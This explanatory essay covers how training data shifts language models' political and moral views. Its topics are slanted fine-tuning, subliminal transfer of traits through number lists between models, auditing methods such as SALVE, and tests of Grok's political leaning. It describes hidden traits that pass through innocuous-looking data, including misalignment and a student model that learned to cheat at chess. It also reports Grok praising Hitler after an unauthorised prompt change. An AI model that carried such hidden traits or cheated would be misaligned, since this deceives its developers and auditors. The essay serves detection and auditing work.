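The best behavioural evidence comes from music. The team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 100 short questions about musical taste, with answers that preferred country to hip-hop. On the Political Compass, a questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social axis, the original model fell firmly in the left-libertarian quarter. The country fan fell in the right-authoritarian one. On a German voting-advice test, its agreement with the AfD, the party furthest to the right in parliament, rose from 24% to 89%. Liking country music gives nobody a reason to support a German policy, but in the training text it may be a clue to the speaker's politics. (A few answers were more direct clues. One recommended songs for children with lyrics that "aren't filthy".)

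The model trained on classical music took on the voice of a snobbish professor, answered a question about transgender people with a conservative lecture on chromosomes, and moved slightly to the left on the environment. This is subtler evidence that the model adopted a character, since a character might produce that mixture and a uniform shift to the left or right would not. Research on model internals supports a similar explanation for emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues found features resembling personas that caused the harmful behaviour, and Soligo and colleagues found that a broad change was easier for a model to learn than a narrow one. Nobody has yet shown the same for the economics models.

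Some results fit the explanation poorly. The economics models' preferences about physical directions also changed. Asked whether to turn left or right at a fork, the original model chose right 45% of the time, the right-leaning copy 49% and the left-leaning copy 36%. Preferences between clockwise and anticlockwise changed similarly. Free-market economics has no obvious connection to turning right, so part of the effect may be a simple association between words. If the speaker is what matters, describing the economist in the prompt should also work well, but this changed the original model's tone more than its politics. Safety training may make the model more resistant to such a prompt than to fine-tuning.

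Another possible cause is that models store many concepts in overlapping sets of internal numbers, so strengthening one concept may also strengthen those that overlap with it. Minegishi and colleagues explain emergent misalignment this way. Concepts that often occur together in text may also overlap more, which makes this explanation hard to distinguish from speaker inference using only the model's answers.

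Better experiments could show whether free-market training answers shift a model's views on crime because the model infers what kind of person wrote them, or because they move it along a general left-right scale. One experiment would keep the answers but add clear signs that their author is a libertarian who supports open borders and shorter prison sentences. If the model infers a speaker, its answers on crime should move left, but if it moves along a general scale, they should still move right. Another experiment would suppress the model's internal features for the inferred character. If its views on crime stayed conservative, that would be strong evidence against speaker inference. Graham and colleagues propose a similar internal test and say the cause is still unknown.

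### The thinner evidence on moral reasoning

The results on moral questions in the table above show only whether answers sound left-wing or right-wing, not whether the model weighs duties, consequences or harm differently. Few experiments fine-tune a model on a moral corpus and then test its judgement on new dilemmas, so there is less evidence on moral reasoning than on policy stances.

Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*. They fine-tuned seven commercial and open models on 36 questionnaire items that measure Machiavellianism, the tendency to manipulate people for one's own ends. The models were trained to strongly agree or strongly disagree with each item, whichever was more Machiavellian. The researchers then gave them 20 dilemmas. In ten, causing harm would achieve a greater good, so a utilitarian might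 accept it while someone who follows strict duties would not. In the other ten, both would reject the harm. On average, the models' acceptance of harm rose from 49.6% to 71.2% in the first group and from 22.3% to 54.0% in the second.

The design makes it possible to estimate what changed. Let U be the strength of utilitarian concern, D the strength of duty-based concern, and R the share of dilemmas in which a model rejects the harm. The standard method assumes that

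U = R(both reject) − R(only duty rejects)

D = R(only duty rejects) / (1 − U)

For the original models, the published averages give U = 0.777 − 0.504 = 0.27 and D = 0.504 / 0.727 = 0.69. After fine-tuning, U is 0.17 and D is 0.35. Both kinds of moral concern fell, and concern for duty fell by about half, so the models' greater acceptance of harm for the greater good does not show a turn towards utilitarianism. Random answers would give a figure close to the 54%, but not the 71% on the other dilemmas. The results also varied widely between runs and models.

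This is evidence that a very small dataset can affect judgement on unseen dilemmas. It is weaker evidence that innocuous data can do the same, because many of the items were openly antisocial. OpenAI's rules blocked 20 of the 64 statements in a psychopathy questionnaire the team used.

*MoralReason* offers indirect evidence. It trained a small model on 119 dilemmas and tested it on 50 others. On a scale where the scores for three moral theories add up to 1, the model's utilitarian score rose from 0.21 to 0.96 and its duty-based score, in a separate run, from 0.21 to 0.66. But the training used reinforcement learning that rewarded the desired choice and the vocabulary of the chosen theory, so it does not show the effect of training on a slanted corpus. Claude had decided which choice counted as utilitarian, and the team reported the best score on the test dilemmas reached during training,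 which inflates the result. The experiment on ethical personas is closer to training on a narrow corpus, and in it narrow samples moved the model less than broad training did.

Some evidence also suggests that moral lessons may not generalize far. *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (2025) found that learned moral judgement carried over to new situations that closely resembled the training ones. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025), which fine-tuned models on survey-style ratings of values, warns that any transfer may not extend beyond the datasets and models it used.

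Experiments that fine-tune a model on a religious corpus and test it on unrelated dilemmas are hard to find. *FaithfulBench* (2026) describes work by Hwang that put scripture in the prompt instead. The scripture raised scores on a test of virtue for larger models but not smaller ones, and changed how a model played a game about dividing money. As the economics experiment showed, the effect of a prompt can be a poor predictor of the effect of training.

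### Why checking each item is not enough

People usually check a fine-tuning set by reading some or all of its examples and removing any that are false or offensive. Graham and colleagues reviewed every example themselves for accuracy and for staying on topic. Apart from the deliberately false food advice, the answers passed, but the models' views on unrelated subjects still shifted.

The slant goes unnoticed in such a review because the reviewer never compares an answer with the one that could have taken its place. Each of the 200 economics questions had at least two acceptable answers, one from each side. Choosing one answer per question gives 2²⁰⁰ possible datasets, and a reviewer who approves both answers to every question must approve all of them, including the one with 200 right-leaning answers. The reviewer judges each answer singly and so misses a slant that lies in the whole selection.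 In the calculation about the conservative academic, each answer changed the odds by a factor of only 1.1, which a reader could easily overlook.

Reviewing the whole set would work better. A company could label the political lean of every answer and count the labels, much as Ceron and colleagues did with pretraining documents. This might work even for answers about musical taste, which six language models scored without being given the intended side. They often rated the answers neutral, but when they assigned a side, it matched the team's label 91% of the time. However, a reviewer would have to think of counting political lean in a dataset about songs, and detecting another kind of slant would require a different count.

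The company could also question the model on unrelated subjects before and after fine-tuning. The comparison can reveal a shift even when nobody recognises the slant in the data, but only on the subjects the company thinks to include. As with the length filter in the rent-cap example, the data alone would not show whether anyone meant to change the model's politics.

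## Traits passed on through data that shows no sign of them

A reviewer can check answers about tax or even music for political lean, but a list of random numbers shows none. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in 2025 that such lists can still pass a preference from one model to another, an effect they named subliminal learning. *Nature* published the study in April 2026. In their experiments, a "teacher" model with some trait produces material unrelated to it, and a "student" model trained on that material often acquires the trait. In the economics fine-tuning, by contrast, the slant was in the visible meaning of the answers.

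### The number experiment

The teacher is an ordinary model whose system prompt tells it that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. The researchers ask it to continue short lists of numbers. Given 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, one teacher continued with 654, 823, 571, 298 and 436. The researchers discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. They then fine-tune the student, a fresh copy of the same model without the owl prompt, on thousands of the remaining lists. Finally, they ask the student to name its favourite animal, wording the question 50 different ways.

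Later teams have repeated the experiment, with widely varying results. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) used 25,800 lists from a cat-loving copy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. Their most affected student named the cat 87% of the time, while the untrained model names a given target animal about 5% of the time, averaged over four animals. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students of a crimson-loving teacher named crimson as their favourite colour in 65% of answers, but students of an owl-loving teacher named the owl in only 9%.

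Models can pass on harmful traits as well as a fondness for owls. According to Nature Asia's *人工知能:LLMの特性はデータに含まれる隠れたシグナルをつうじてほかのモデルに漏れ出すかもしれない*, a Japanese press summary, Cloud's team trained a student on number lists from a misaligned teacher after removing numbers with negative associations. The student still produced harmful answers.

Cloud and colleagues searched the number lists for the trait and did not find it. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) recount in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that LLM judges could not identify it, and neither could a model given hundreds or thousands of the examples in its prompt. Shuffling the numbers within each reply eliminated the effect, so the signal depends on the order of the numbers as well as on which ones appear.

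### Why copying numbers can copy a preference

Cloud and colleagues attribute the effect to the teacher and the student starting from the same weights. A model's numbers and opinions both come from its weights, so a change to the weights that makes the student's numbers more like the teacher's tends to make its opinions more like the teacher's too.

A toy model with two weights, w₁ and w₂, shows how this works. Both weights start at 0. The model outputs the number w₁ + 2w₂, and the strength of its preference for owls is 3w₁ + w₂.

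1. Training the teacher to like owls moves its weights in the direction that raises the owl score fastest, which is (3, 1). A step to (0.3, 0.1) raises the owl score to 1.0. As a side effect, the number output rises to 0.5.
2. The student starts at (0, 0) and learns only that the number output should be 0.5. It moves in the direction that raises the number output fastest, which is (1, 2), and gets there at (0.1, 0.2).
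3. At those weights the student's owl score is 0.5, half the teacher's, although its training never involved owls.

The student's owl score rises unless the owl direction o and the number direction n are exactly at right angles. Here, o = (3, 1) and n = (1, 2). The teacher's step changes its number output in proportion to the overlap n·o, and copying that change moves the student's owl score in proportion to n·o again. The total effect is proportional to (n·o)², which cannot be negative. If the overlap were negative, the teacher's number would fall, and copying that fall would still raise the student's owl score.

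This isn't guaranteed for a student with different internal connections. If its owl score were 3w₁ − 2w₂, the same step to (0.1, 0.2) would reproduce the teacher's number but lower the owl score to −0.1. Two networks that start from different weights usually differ in this way.

The theorem by Cloud and colleagues generalises the toy case. If the student starts from the teacher's original weights, or close to them, one small training step to imitate the teacher's outputs on any inputs will not move it away from what the teacher learned. The step will move it closer if those outputs reflect any of the teacher's change. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that this holds only near the shared starting point and does not guarantee that the student keeps moving toward the teacher over a whole training run. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) adds that the effect weakens when the student is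 trained on very few outputs compared with the number of features inside the network.

In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested whether imitating a teacher keeps pushing a student towards the teacher's traits over many training steps. They used a small network that reads handwritten digits and has three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned the digits. The student, which started with the same weights as the teacher, saw only images of random noise and learned to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs. It then classified 55% of real digits correctly, where guessing would give 10%. On 78% of training steps, imitating the teacher also pushed the student towards reading digits, though the overlap between the two directions was tiny (an average cosine of 0.0075, where 1 would mean the same direction).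 When the researchers removed that overlap from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the meaningless outputs as well as before. This is strong evidence that the overlap passes on the trait in a small network.

The theorem fits the owl experiment less well because it describes a teacher whose weights have changed, while the owl-loving teacher usually has the same weights as the student and differs only in its prompt. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes this case as the student learning to behave as if it had the teacher's prompt, because that is the best way to predict the teacher's numbers.

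It is also unclear whether the numbers are faintly related in meaning to the trait. For example, a cat-loving model might write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. Hadley and Gultepe tested this by adding random noise to the shared weights before making the teacher and the student. If the transfer depended on learned associations, the noise should have weakened it, but the transfer became 1.9 times stronger in Gemma and 1.3 times stronger in Llama. Accidental connections in the network therefore probably matter more than meaning, although Hadley and Gultepe tried only one version of the test.

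### When the effect weakens or fails

The original effect appeared between copies of the same model but not between different models, such as GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model. Later work has found weak transfer through number data between different base models. Transfer is easier when the teacher writes ordinary text instead of numbers. However, Feng and colleagues report that people and LLM judges can often detect the preference in such text, so part of that effect may come from faint visible cues.

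A change of prompt can also hide the trait. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) used Qwen's standard system prompt when training student models on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves. At one setting, a student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when tested with the same prompt, but in only 13% with no system prompt, not far above the untrained model's 9%. An auditor who tested the student with a different prompt could miss the preference.

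Researchers disagreed for several months about which training methods let traits pass this way. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses little compute because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The add-on's "rank" limits how many independent changes it can make. Nief and colleagues found the strongest transfer at intermediate ranks and none when they retrained all the weights, and concluded that LoRA was the cause. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no transfer from full retraining, in three model families.

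Feng and colleagues showed in November 2026 that these results also depended on the learning rate (the size of each training step) and the amount of data. The earlier comparison had used one learning rate for every rank. When the team tuned it for each rank separately, the lowest ranks transferred the trait most strongly. With 25,800 lists, a fully retrained student named the cat 3% of the time, against 87% for the smallest add-on. With 500,000 lists, full retraining also transferred the preference strongly. Repeating a small dataset many times did not have the same effect as adding new lists. The team reported each method at the learning rate that brought out the trait most, so 87% is closer to the maximum than to a typical result.

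The same file can therefore look harmless after one training run and markedly change a model after another. The result also depends on how the test is worded. Many of these students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal when answering everyday questions.

### More complex traits

A one-line prompt can give a model a favourite animal, so it was unclear whether more complicated traits could pass through unrelated data. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to count letters in a string of words, then fine-tuned students on its answers to unrelated instructions. The students' accuracy at counting letters rose from 27% to 44%, and to 60% when the team restricted which weights could change. A control student, trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions, stayed at 27%.

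The team also passed on a teacher's habit of answering in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student trained on that teacher's number lists answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and never for prompts with male names. In another test, the teacher cheated at a computer chess game. Its student tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model and at most 7% for students of non-cheating teachers.

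Conditional habits matter in politics because a model could favour one side on a single subject and look balanced elsewhere. Dubiński and colleagues cite secret loyalties to a person or government as a reason for concern, but did not test any. The chess students also learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which hold far more information than the text. Someone who collects a model's text from the web would not have those probabilities. The letter-counting students learned from text alone.

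### What the political tests show

In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on 8,747 harmless-looking answers written by a model told to admire Ronald Reagan. When asked for a favourite leader, the fine-tuned model named Reagan in 98.4% of its answers, up from 9.4% before. A similar dataset about the United Kingdom raised the share of answers naming that country only from 5.4% to 11.2%. Feng and colleagues also found transfer for Reagan, the United Kingdom and Catholicism with a small Gemma model. Some transfers of this kind survive attempts to filter the data.

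These datasets consist of ordinary text, so they may contain traces that people can sometimes detect. The experiments also measured how often a model names a target, which is very different from measuring its stance. A model that names Reagan almost every time might still support higher taxes, but the experiments did not test this. Wang and colleagues included the model's written reasoning when they searched for the name, so some of the 98.4% may have mentioned Reagan without choosing him.

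A teacher that dislikes its target can help test whether students learn an attitude or only a subject. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, students of a crimson-hating teacher named crimson as their favourite colour 3% of the time, compared with 65% for students of a crimson-loving teacher, so the number lists carried some of the attitude. But students whose teachers hated the target still gave it a higher probability than the original model did, which suggests that they had also picked up the subject. Comparing teachers that admire and despise a politician, then asking their students about policy, would give much better evidence about ideology. Nature Asia notes that Cloud and colleagues called the traits they studied simplistic.

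For now, the evidence that data can shift policy views is far stronger for text with a visible slant, as in the economics experiment, than for data with a hidden one.

### Recovering the trait as a prompt

Hu and colleagues' method, SALVE, released in September 2026, tries to work out from a dataset what prompt the teacher had. It relies on a simple fact about prediction. If a model tries to predict the teacher's replies while using some prompt s, then

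average loss with s = unpredictability of the replies + mismatch between s and the teacher's prompt

The mismatch is zero for the teacher's real prompt and positive for other prompts, so the real prompt predicts the data best. (The proof assumes unlimited, unfiltered data, which real datasets only approximate.)

The number lists look random to a person, but the published losses show that they hold information about the prompt behind them. On lists from animal-loving teachers, the model that wrote them had an average loss of 0.410 with the real prompt and 0.516 with Qwen's standard one. If these are averages per token, as is usual, each token is about 1.11 times as likely under the real prompt, and a sequence of 100 tokens is about 40,000 times as likely.

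SALVE searches in stages because there are too many possible prompts to try them all. It first replaces the system prompt with 128 blocks of numbers and adjusts them until the model predicts the dataset well, leaving the model's weights unchanged. It then prompts the same model to describe this artificial prompt in words. Because the replies are often generic, SALVE builds the text one sentence at a time. In each of 12 rounds, it tries 64 continuations and keeps the four that best help the model predict the dataset.

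The prompt that SALVE recovered contained the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. One described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". An earlier method that also puts an artificial prompt into words succeeded in 17 of 20 runs, while seven other prompt-search methods never succeeded. SALVE also identified the trait in datasets that had barely changed a student. This is useful because a developer cannot know in advance every way that others will train on a dataset. When the team diluted the data with unrelated numbers, SALVE began to fail at about the point when the data stopped affecting students.

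SALVE worked much less well when the teacher's preference did not come from a prompt. For "steered" teachers, whose preference came from changes to their internal activations, it named the animal in only 22 of 108 runs. In another 36, one of the candidate prompts named the animal, but SALVE selected a different one that fitted the data better. A teacher that had acquired political views through fine-tuning might be similarly difficult, since there may be no single prompt that describes it.

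The animal tests also made success easy to recognise, because the researchers knew which word to look for. In a harder test, the preference data carried hidden flattery or malice, and an LLM had to guess from each recovered prompt how the data would change a model. For almost every model tested, at least one of three runs gave a prompt that led to the right guess most of the time, while prompts from randomly chosen data almost never did. But some recovered prompts contained invented details, such as a mention of carbohydrates in one about flattery. An auditor who found a politician's name in such a prompt would therefore need to repeat the search before accusing anyone.

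### Gradient signals and predictions before training

Another approach is to examine the gradient, which shows how training on an example would change a model. Hadley and Gultepe averaged the gradients over datasets from steered teachers and compared them with the internal directions that represent various animals. The gradients clearly pointed towards the right animal in Gemma, but the match was weaker in Llama. For prompted teachers, the more common case, the gradients gave no usable signal in either model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* found a weak signal in prompted data by subtracting the gradients of clean number lists, so a clean comparison set may help.

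In both studies, the researchers already had the direction for the right trait. Hadley and Gultepe admit that they would probably not have recognised the signal without it. Needing to know the trait in advance may be less of a problem in politics, where an auditor could list parties, leaders and disputed policies. But the auditor would miss a loyalty to someone who wasn't on the list.

Wang and colleagues try to predict a dataset's effect without training on it. They run the dataset through the original model, average the internal activations, and add a multiple of that average to the model's activations while it answers a question such as who its favourite leader is. If the data would push the model towards Reagan, the altered model should name him more often. The results for Qwen3-14B were mixed:

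| Target | Before training | After training | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The method predicted the correct direction of change for three targets but greatly underestimated the size of the change for Reagan. For New York, it predicted a rise when there was a steep fall. It took about a fifth to a quarter of the computing time of training. The team tried a range of multiples for each case and reported the best result, but a real auditor could not tell which result was best without already knowing the answer. The datasets also contained only biased data, and the team expects mixtures of biased and unbiased data to be harder.

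Even so, it did better than searching the text. A keyword filter and GPT-4o both found nothing in any of the four datasets, even though GPT-4o's instructions explained subliminal learning and listed the themes to look for. This seems to conflict with Feng and colleagues' report that judges can often spot the preference in similar text. The results may differ because GPT-4o scored each answer separately, and a pattern too weak to notice in one answer may be visible across hundreds.

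### Records of which model wrote the data

Feng and colleagues point out that language models now write training data, filter corpora and judge answers for other models. Developers still need to read model-written data because reading finds errors and overt bias, but it is not always enough. Existing detection methods work best when the auditor already suspects a particular trait or the teacher model had a simple prompt.

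Auditors can check for hidden traits more easily if they have a record of which model generated the training data. If a model wrote a set of arithmetic exercises, for example, they can ask it about immigration and taxes, which is much easier than detecting political views in the exercises themselves. They can also use the record to check whether that model and the new one share a base model, since hidden traits pass most strongly when they do.

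Recording only the name of the model that generated the data is not enough. In most of these experiments, the owl-loving teacher and the neutral model were the same model with different system prompts, so a log that listed only "Qwen2.5-7B" would be identical for both. The European disclosure form covers which models generated synthetic data, and California's law covers only whether a developer used any. A useful record would also include the model's exact version, any fine-tuning, the full system prompt and the filters later applied to the data.

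An auditor could partly check such a record. If a supplier states that its number lists came from Qwen with the standard prompt, the auditor can generate new lists that way, apply the same filters, and compare how well the model predicts each set when given that prompt. If the supplier had used a cat-loving prompt instead, the model should predict its lists worse than the new ones, by roughly the 0.106 gap derived from Hu and colleagues' figures. The check would need access to the model's probabilities. Different sampling settings could also produce a gap, so a mismatch would justify questioning the supplier but wouldn't prove deceit.

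Text collected from the web usually has no record of its origin, and copies lose their source, as the reposted state media articles did. Passing on a trait with no visible trace requires a shared base model, which offers some protection because chatbot text from an unrelated company is unlikely to transmit the trait. The risk is greater within a developer's own family of models, where one model often generates training data for the next, and the developer is in the best position to log where that data came from.

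## Grok and other commercial chatbots tested for political leaning

In June 2025 Elon Musk wrote on X that his company xAI would use its chatbot, Grok, to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and then retrain the model on the result. LatestLY's *Grok 3.5 Will Add Missing Information, Feature Advanced Reasoning* reproduces the post, in which Musk complained of "far too much garbage" in any model trained on uncorrected data. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"*, he also asked X users to submit "divisive facts" for the training, by which he meant statements that are politically incorrect but true.

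Rewriting combines two of the four operations of curation, removing and writing. TelecomLive's *Grok can rewrite Wikipedia to remove falsehoods and add missing context* quotes Musk explaining the procedure on a podcast that September. He said Grok reads a Wikipedia page, a book or a website, determines what is true, half true, false or missing, and writes a corrected version. Given an article on the rent cap, Grok might keep every accurate sentence and add a paragraph about cancelled building projects as missing context. The new version could be entirely true, but choosing what to add requires a judgment about what matters, and under this plan a model would make that judgment for its own successor.

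### Grokipedia

xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok writes and edits, on 27 October 2025. Musk said his team had told Grok to go through the top million Wikipedia articles and "add, modify and delete", as Tuquero (2025) reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Many entries were near copies of Wikipedia's, and Fortune (2025) noted that they ended with a notice acknowledging the source. Where the text differed, PolitiFact found the sourcing poor and errors common.

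Grokipedia is the best public sample of what Grok does when it rewrites a reference work, because anyone can compare an entry with the corresponding Wikipedia article. For a site-wide comparison, *What did Elon change?* (2025) collected 883,858 articles, or 99.8% of the total, within days of the launch. It cites earlier reviewers who found that the site aligned with Musk's political views. It also cites Taha Yasseri's study of 1,800 heavily edited articles, which found Grokipedia highly derivative of Wikipedia but with less careful attribution.

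Grok soon became the main source of proposed edits to Grokipedia as well as their reviewer, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, examined 225,496 suggested edits and attributed 57.8% of them to Grok's automated accounts. They also found signs of a mass rewrite on 14 March 2026, after which the public log listed many accepted edits as rejected. For example, it listed nine of ten launch-week edits to the entry on the actress Prunella Scales as rejected, although the article seemed to contain them. Editing stopped in late April and resumed in September. Because the log is unreliable, anyone trying to reconstruct how the text acquired a slant would have to rely on archived copies.

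Other companies' chatbots cite Grokipedia too. DiResta and Robertson report an estimate of 356,000 citations across AI systems, compared with about 25 million for Wikipedia. These citations come from live search and don't change a model's weights. If other developers' crawlers also collected the pages for training, that would be value contamination.

### What the company has disclosed about Grok's training

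None of this shows that xAI trained Grok on a rewritten corpus. xAI did not disclose Grok 4's datasets when it released the model in July 2025, according to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*. The fullest account since then is *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), a summary required by European law that the company, now called SpaceXAI, last updated on 12 August 2026. It also covers Grok 4.6, a further-trained version of the same model. It lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, including scientific and legal documents, source code, posts on X, conversations with users, licensed data and material written by contractors.

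The summary mentions neither Grokipedia nor a rewritten corpus, but its categories are broad enough to include both. They include "internally generated data" and synthetic data written by the company's own models, including Grok 4.3, for purposes such as instruction following, reasoning, coding and safety. The summary also says the company curated and filtered the data "for quality and safety". A developer that had rewritten every encyclopedia article could truthfully make the same statements.

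In the part of the European template for listing the most-scraped sites, SpaceXAI names only X. It describes the rest by type, such as educational repositories and government resources, so an auditor cannot match them to news outlets.

Musk's more recent statements about training data concern engineering. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *马斯克：SpaceX的工程数据将被用于训练Grok大模型* (2026), he said in July 2026 that the next model would be trained on SpaceX's engineering data, and Grok 4.5 had already been trained partly on data from the programming tool Cursor. Musk also acknowledged in 2026 that the company had trained Grok partly on the output of OpenAI's models, a practice called distillation. That would tend to make Grok's opinions more like ChatGPT's, the opposite of what his 2025 plan implied.

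### Incidents that xAI traced to prompts or code

Grok's best-known political failures are poor evidence about its training data. For several hours in May 2025, the chatbot brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. In *Don't Change My View*, Kröger and Barkett (2025) call this a known case of a clearly biased system prompt, but they could not study it because xAI never published the altered text.

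In July 2025 Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Fortune (2025) reported that xAI apologised for "the horrific behavior many experienced" and attributed the episode to a code update outside the underlying model. Users then noticed that the newly released Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's views before answering questions on subjects such as Israel and Palestine. Each search brought his opinions into a single answer, but the cause of the searching could lie in the model's prompt, its post-training or what it had learned about who owned it.

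xAI's explanations are a company's account of its own mistakes, and outsiders could not check them fully. They are plausible, though, because the behaviour in May and July appeared suddenly and stopped within days. A change to the weights through retraining usually takes longer to make and to undo.

### The Washington Post's test of June 2026

A year after Musk's announcement, Schaul (2026) tested Grok and five other models for the Washington Post article *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* The questions came from researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford and covered subjects such as the death penalty, taxes on the wealthy and the electoral college. Each model had to answer in 30 words or fewer. A reporter then marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*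 gives the percentages, which all correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 30.

| Model | Answers with only left-leaning positions | Out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 21 |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 13 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 2 |

GPT-5.5 gave a purely right-leaning answer only once. Gemini presented both sides 93% of the time and was the only model to offer an argument for using the military to conquer territory. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but its left-leaning answers still outnumbered them. The right-wing site Gab says it built Arya on "conservative principles", but Arya's answers also leaned left.

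Grok's left-only count differs from Claude's by one question. If the 30 questions are treated as a random sample of political subjects, the 95% confidence interval around Grok's 40% runs from about 25% to 58%. The test can separate GPT-5.5 from Gemini but cannot rank the models in the middle.

Anthropic objected that people do not use Claude this way and that Claude normally has more room for context. The 30-word limit may well have made some answers more one-sided, although Gemini's answers covered both sides within the same limit. OpenAI and Google each said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers. The Post asked each model every question five times and found the shares relatively stable, so a fluke is unlikely, but its instructions on length and style could still have affected the results.

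The scoring also ignores how much space an answer gives each side, so an answer with 25 words for one side and five for the other counts as "both". The Decoder points out that some questions have scientific or human-rights aspects on which a balanced answer could misrepresent the facts.

### Why the score does not show whether anyone curated the data

Grok 4.3's score of 40% doesn't show whether xAI carried out Musk's plan to rewrite the training corpus, or whether the plan worked, because nobody outside the company knows how the model would have answered without any rewriting. The rewritten corpus could have moved it 40 points to the right, from 80%. The model could also have started at 40% and never moved, or started at 30% and moved left. Web text gives a model some leftward lean, if the open corpora are a guide, and training on OpenAI's output would add to it.

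The Decoder draws a stronger conclusion from Grok's answer on trans rights, which was exclusively right-leaning and matched Musk's own position. It sees the answer as a sign of deliberate intervention on certain topics. That may be right, but Grok gave several right-leaning answers and Musk has public opinions on most disputed subjects, so some matches would occur by chance. Posts on X are also part of the training data of the later Grok 4.5. If Grok 4.3 was trained on them too, it could have absorbed the position without anyone intending it.

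The test used the models' APIs with the Post's own system prompt, so the instructions xAI gives the consumer chatbot probably had no effect. This makes the result better evidence about the weights than a test of the app would be, but it still cannot separate the effects of pretraining, post-training and distillation. Only xAI could isolate the effect of rewriting, by training one model on the original documents and another on the rewritten ones.

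A change over time is slightly more informative than a single score. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that, of seven chatbots given political quizzes, only Grok had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted. This is evidence of ideological drift at one company, but it does not identify the cause. A new prompt or new post-training could have produced the change as easily as new pretraining data.

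### Why tests of the same chatbot disagree

Other tests produced different results for Grok. In a May 2026 study, the company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about news and politics. Biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's mostly leaned right, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). Yet Grok 4 scored 96% for even-handedness in Anthropic's own 2025 test.

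These results don't necessarily contradict each other. Forum AI examined answers about news and noted which way the biased ones leaned, while the Post asked for policy positions. A model could support higher taxes on the wealthy and also repeat right-wing errors about an election. Nearly 52% of Grok's answers about elections contained at least one factual error, the worst rate of the four. The tests may also have covered different versions of Grok.

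The oldest method is the forced-choice questionnaire, in which a model must agree or disagree with statements written for voters. Stephanie Brandl and colleagues gave the main chatbots a Danish newspaper's candidate test from the 2022 election and found them centrist or left of centre (University of Copenhagen, *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice*, 2026). The scores can be compared directly with the positions of real candidates, but a chatbot that would normally explain both sides has to choose one.

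A model that tends to agree with statements can also appear ideological on a questionnaire. Suppose a test has 50 statements, agreement is the left-wing answer to 30 of them, and a model agrees with everything. It gives 30 left-wing answers and 20 right-wing ones, so it seems to lean left even though it has no political tendency. Ceron and colleagues guarded against this by including the negation of each statement, but many popular quizzes do not.

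Open-ended answers are closer to what users see, but someone has to score them. One reporter scored them for the Post, and OpenAI's language model gpt-oss-20b gave the same score in 98% of cases. This agreement shows that the categories were clear but not that they were fair, because the model's scores might reflect the same assumptions as the reporter's about what counts as left-wing.

The Dartmouth and Stanford researchers who wrote the questions had instead asked a representative sample of 10,000 Americans whether answers seemed slanted. This makes public opinion the standard, which suits a question about perceived fairness. But an average can hide disagreement. If Democrats rate an answer one point too far right and Republicans rate it one point too far left, the average is zero, as it would be if both groups considered the answer fair. According to the Stanford researcher Andrew Hall,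 the respondents did agree in preferring neutral answers even to those that matched their own party's views.

### The companies' own tests

Paired prompts avoid the need to define the political centre. An auditor asks a chatbot to do the same task for each side, such as writing one essay defending the Democratic position on health care and another defending the Republican one, and checks whether the two are equally good. Anthropic published such a test in November 2025, with a Claude model as the main judge. Two Claude models scored 95% for even-handedness, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro (97%) and Grok 4 (96%) but ahead of GPT-5 (89%) and Meta's Llama 4 (66%), according to Briefly's *Anthropic's bot bias test shows Grok and Gemini are more "evenhanded"*. If Anthropic had designed the test to flatter its own models, two rivals probably would not have scored higher.

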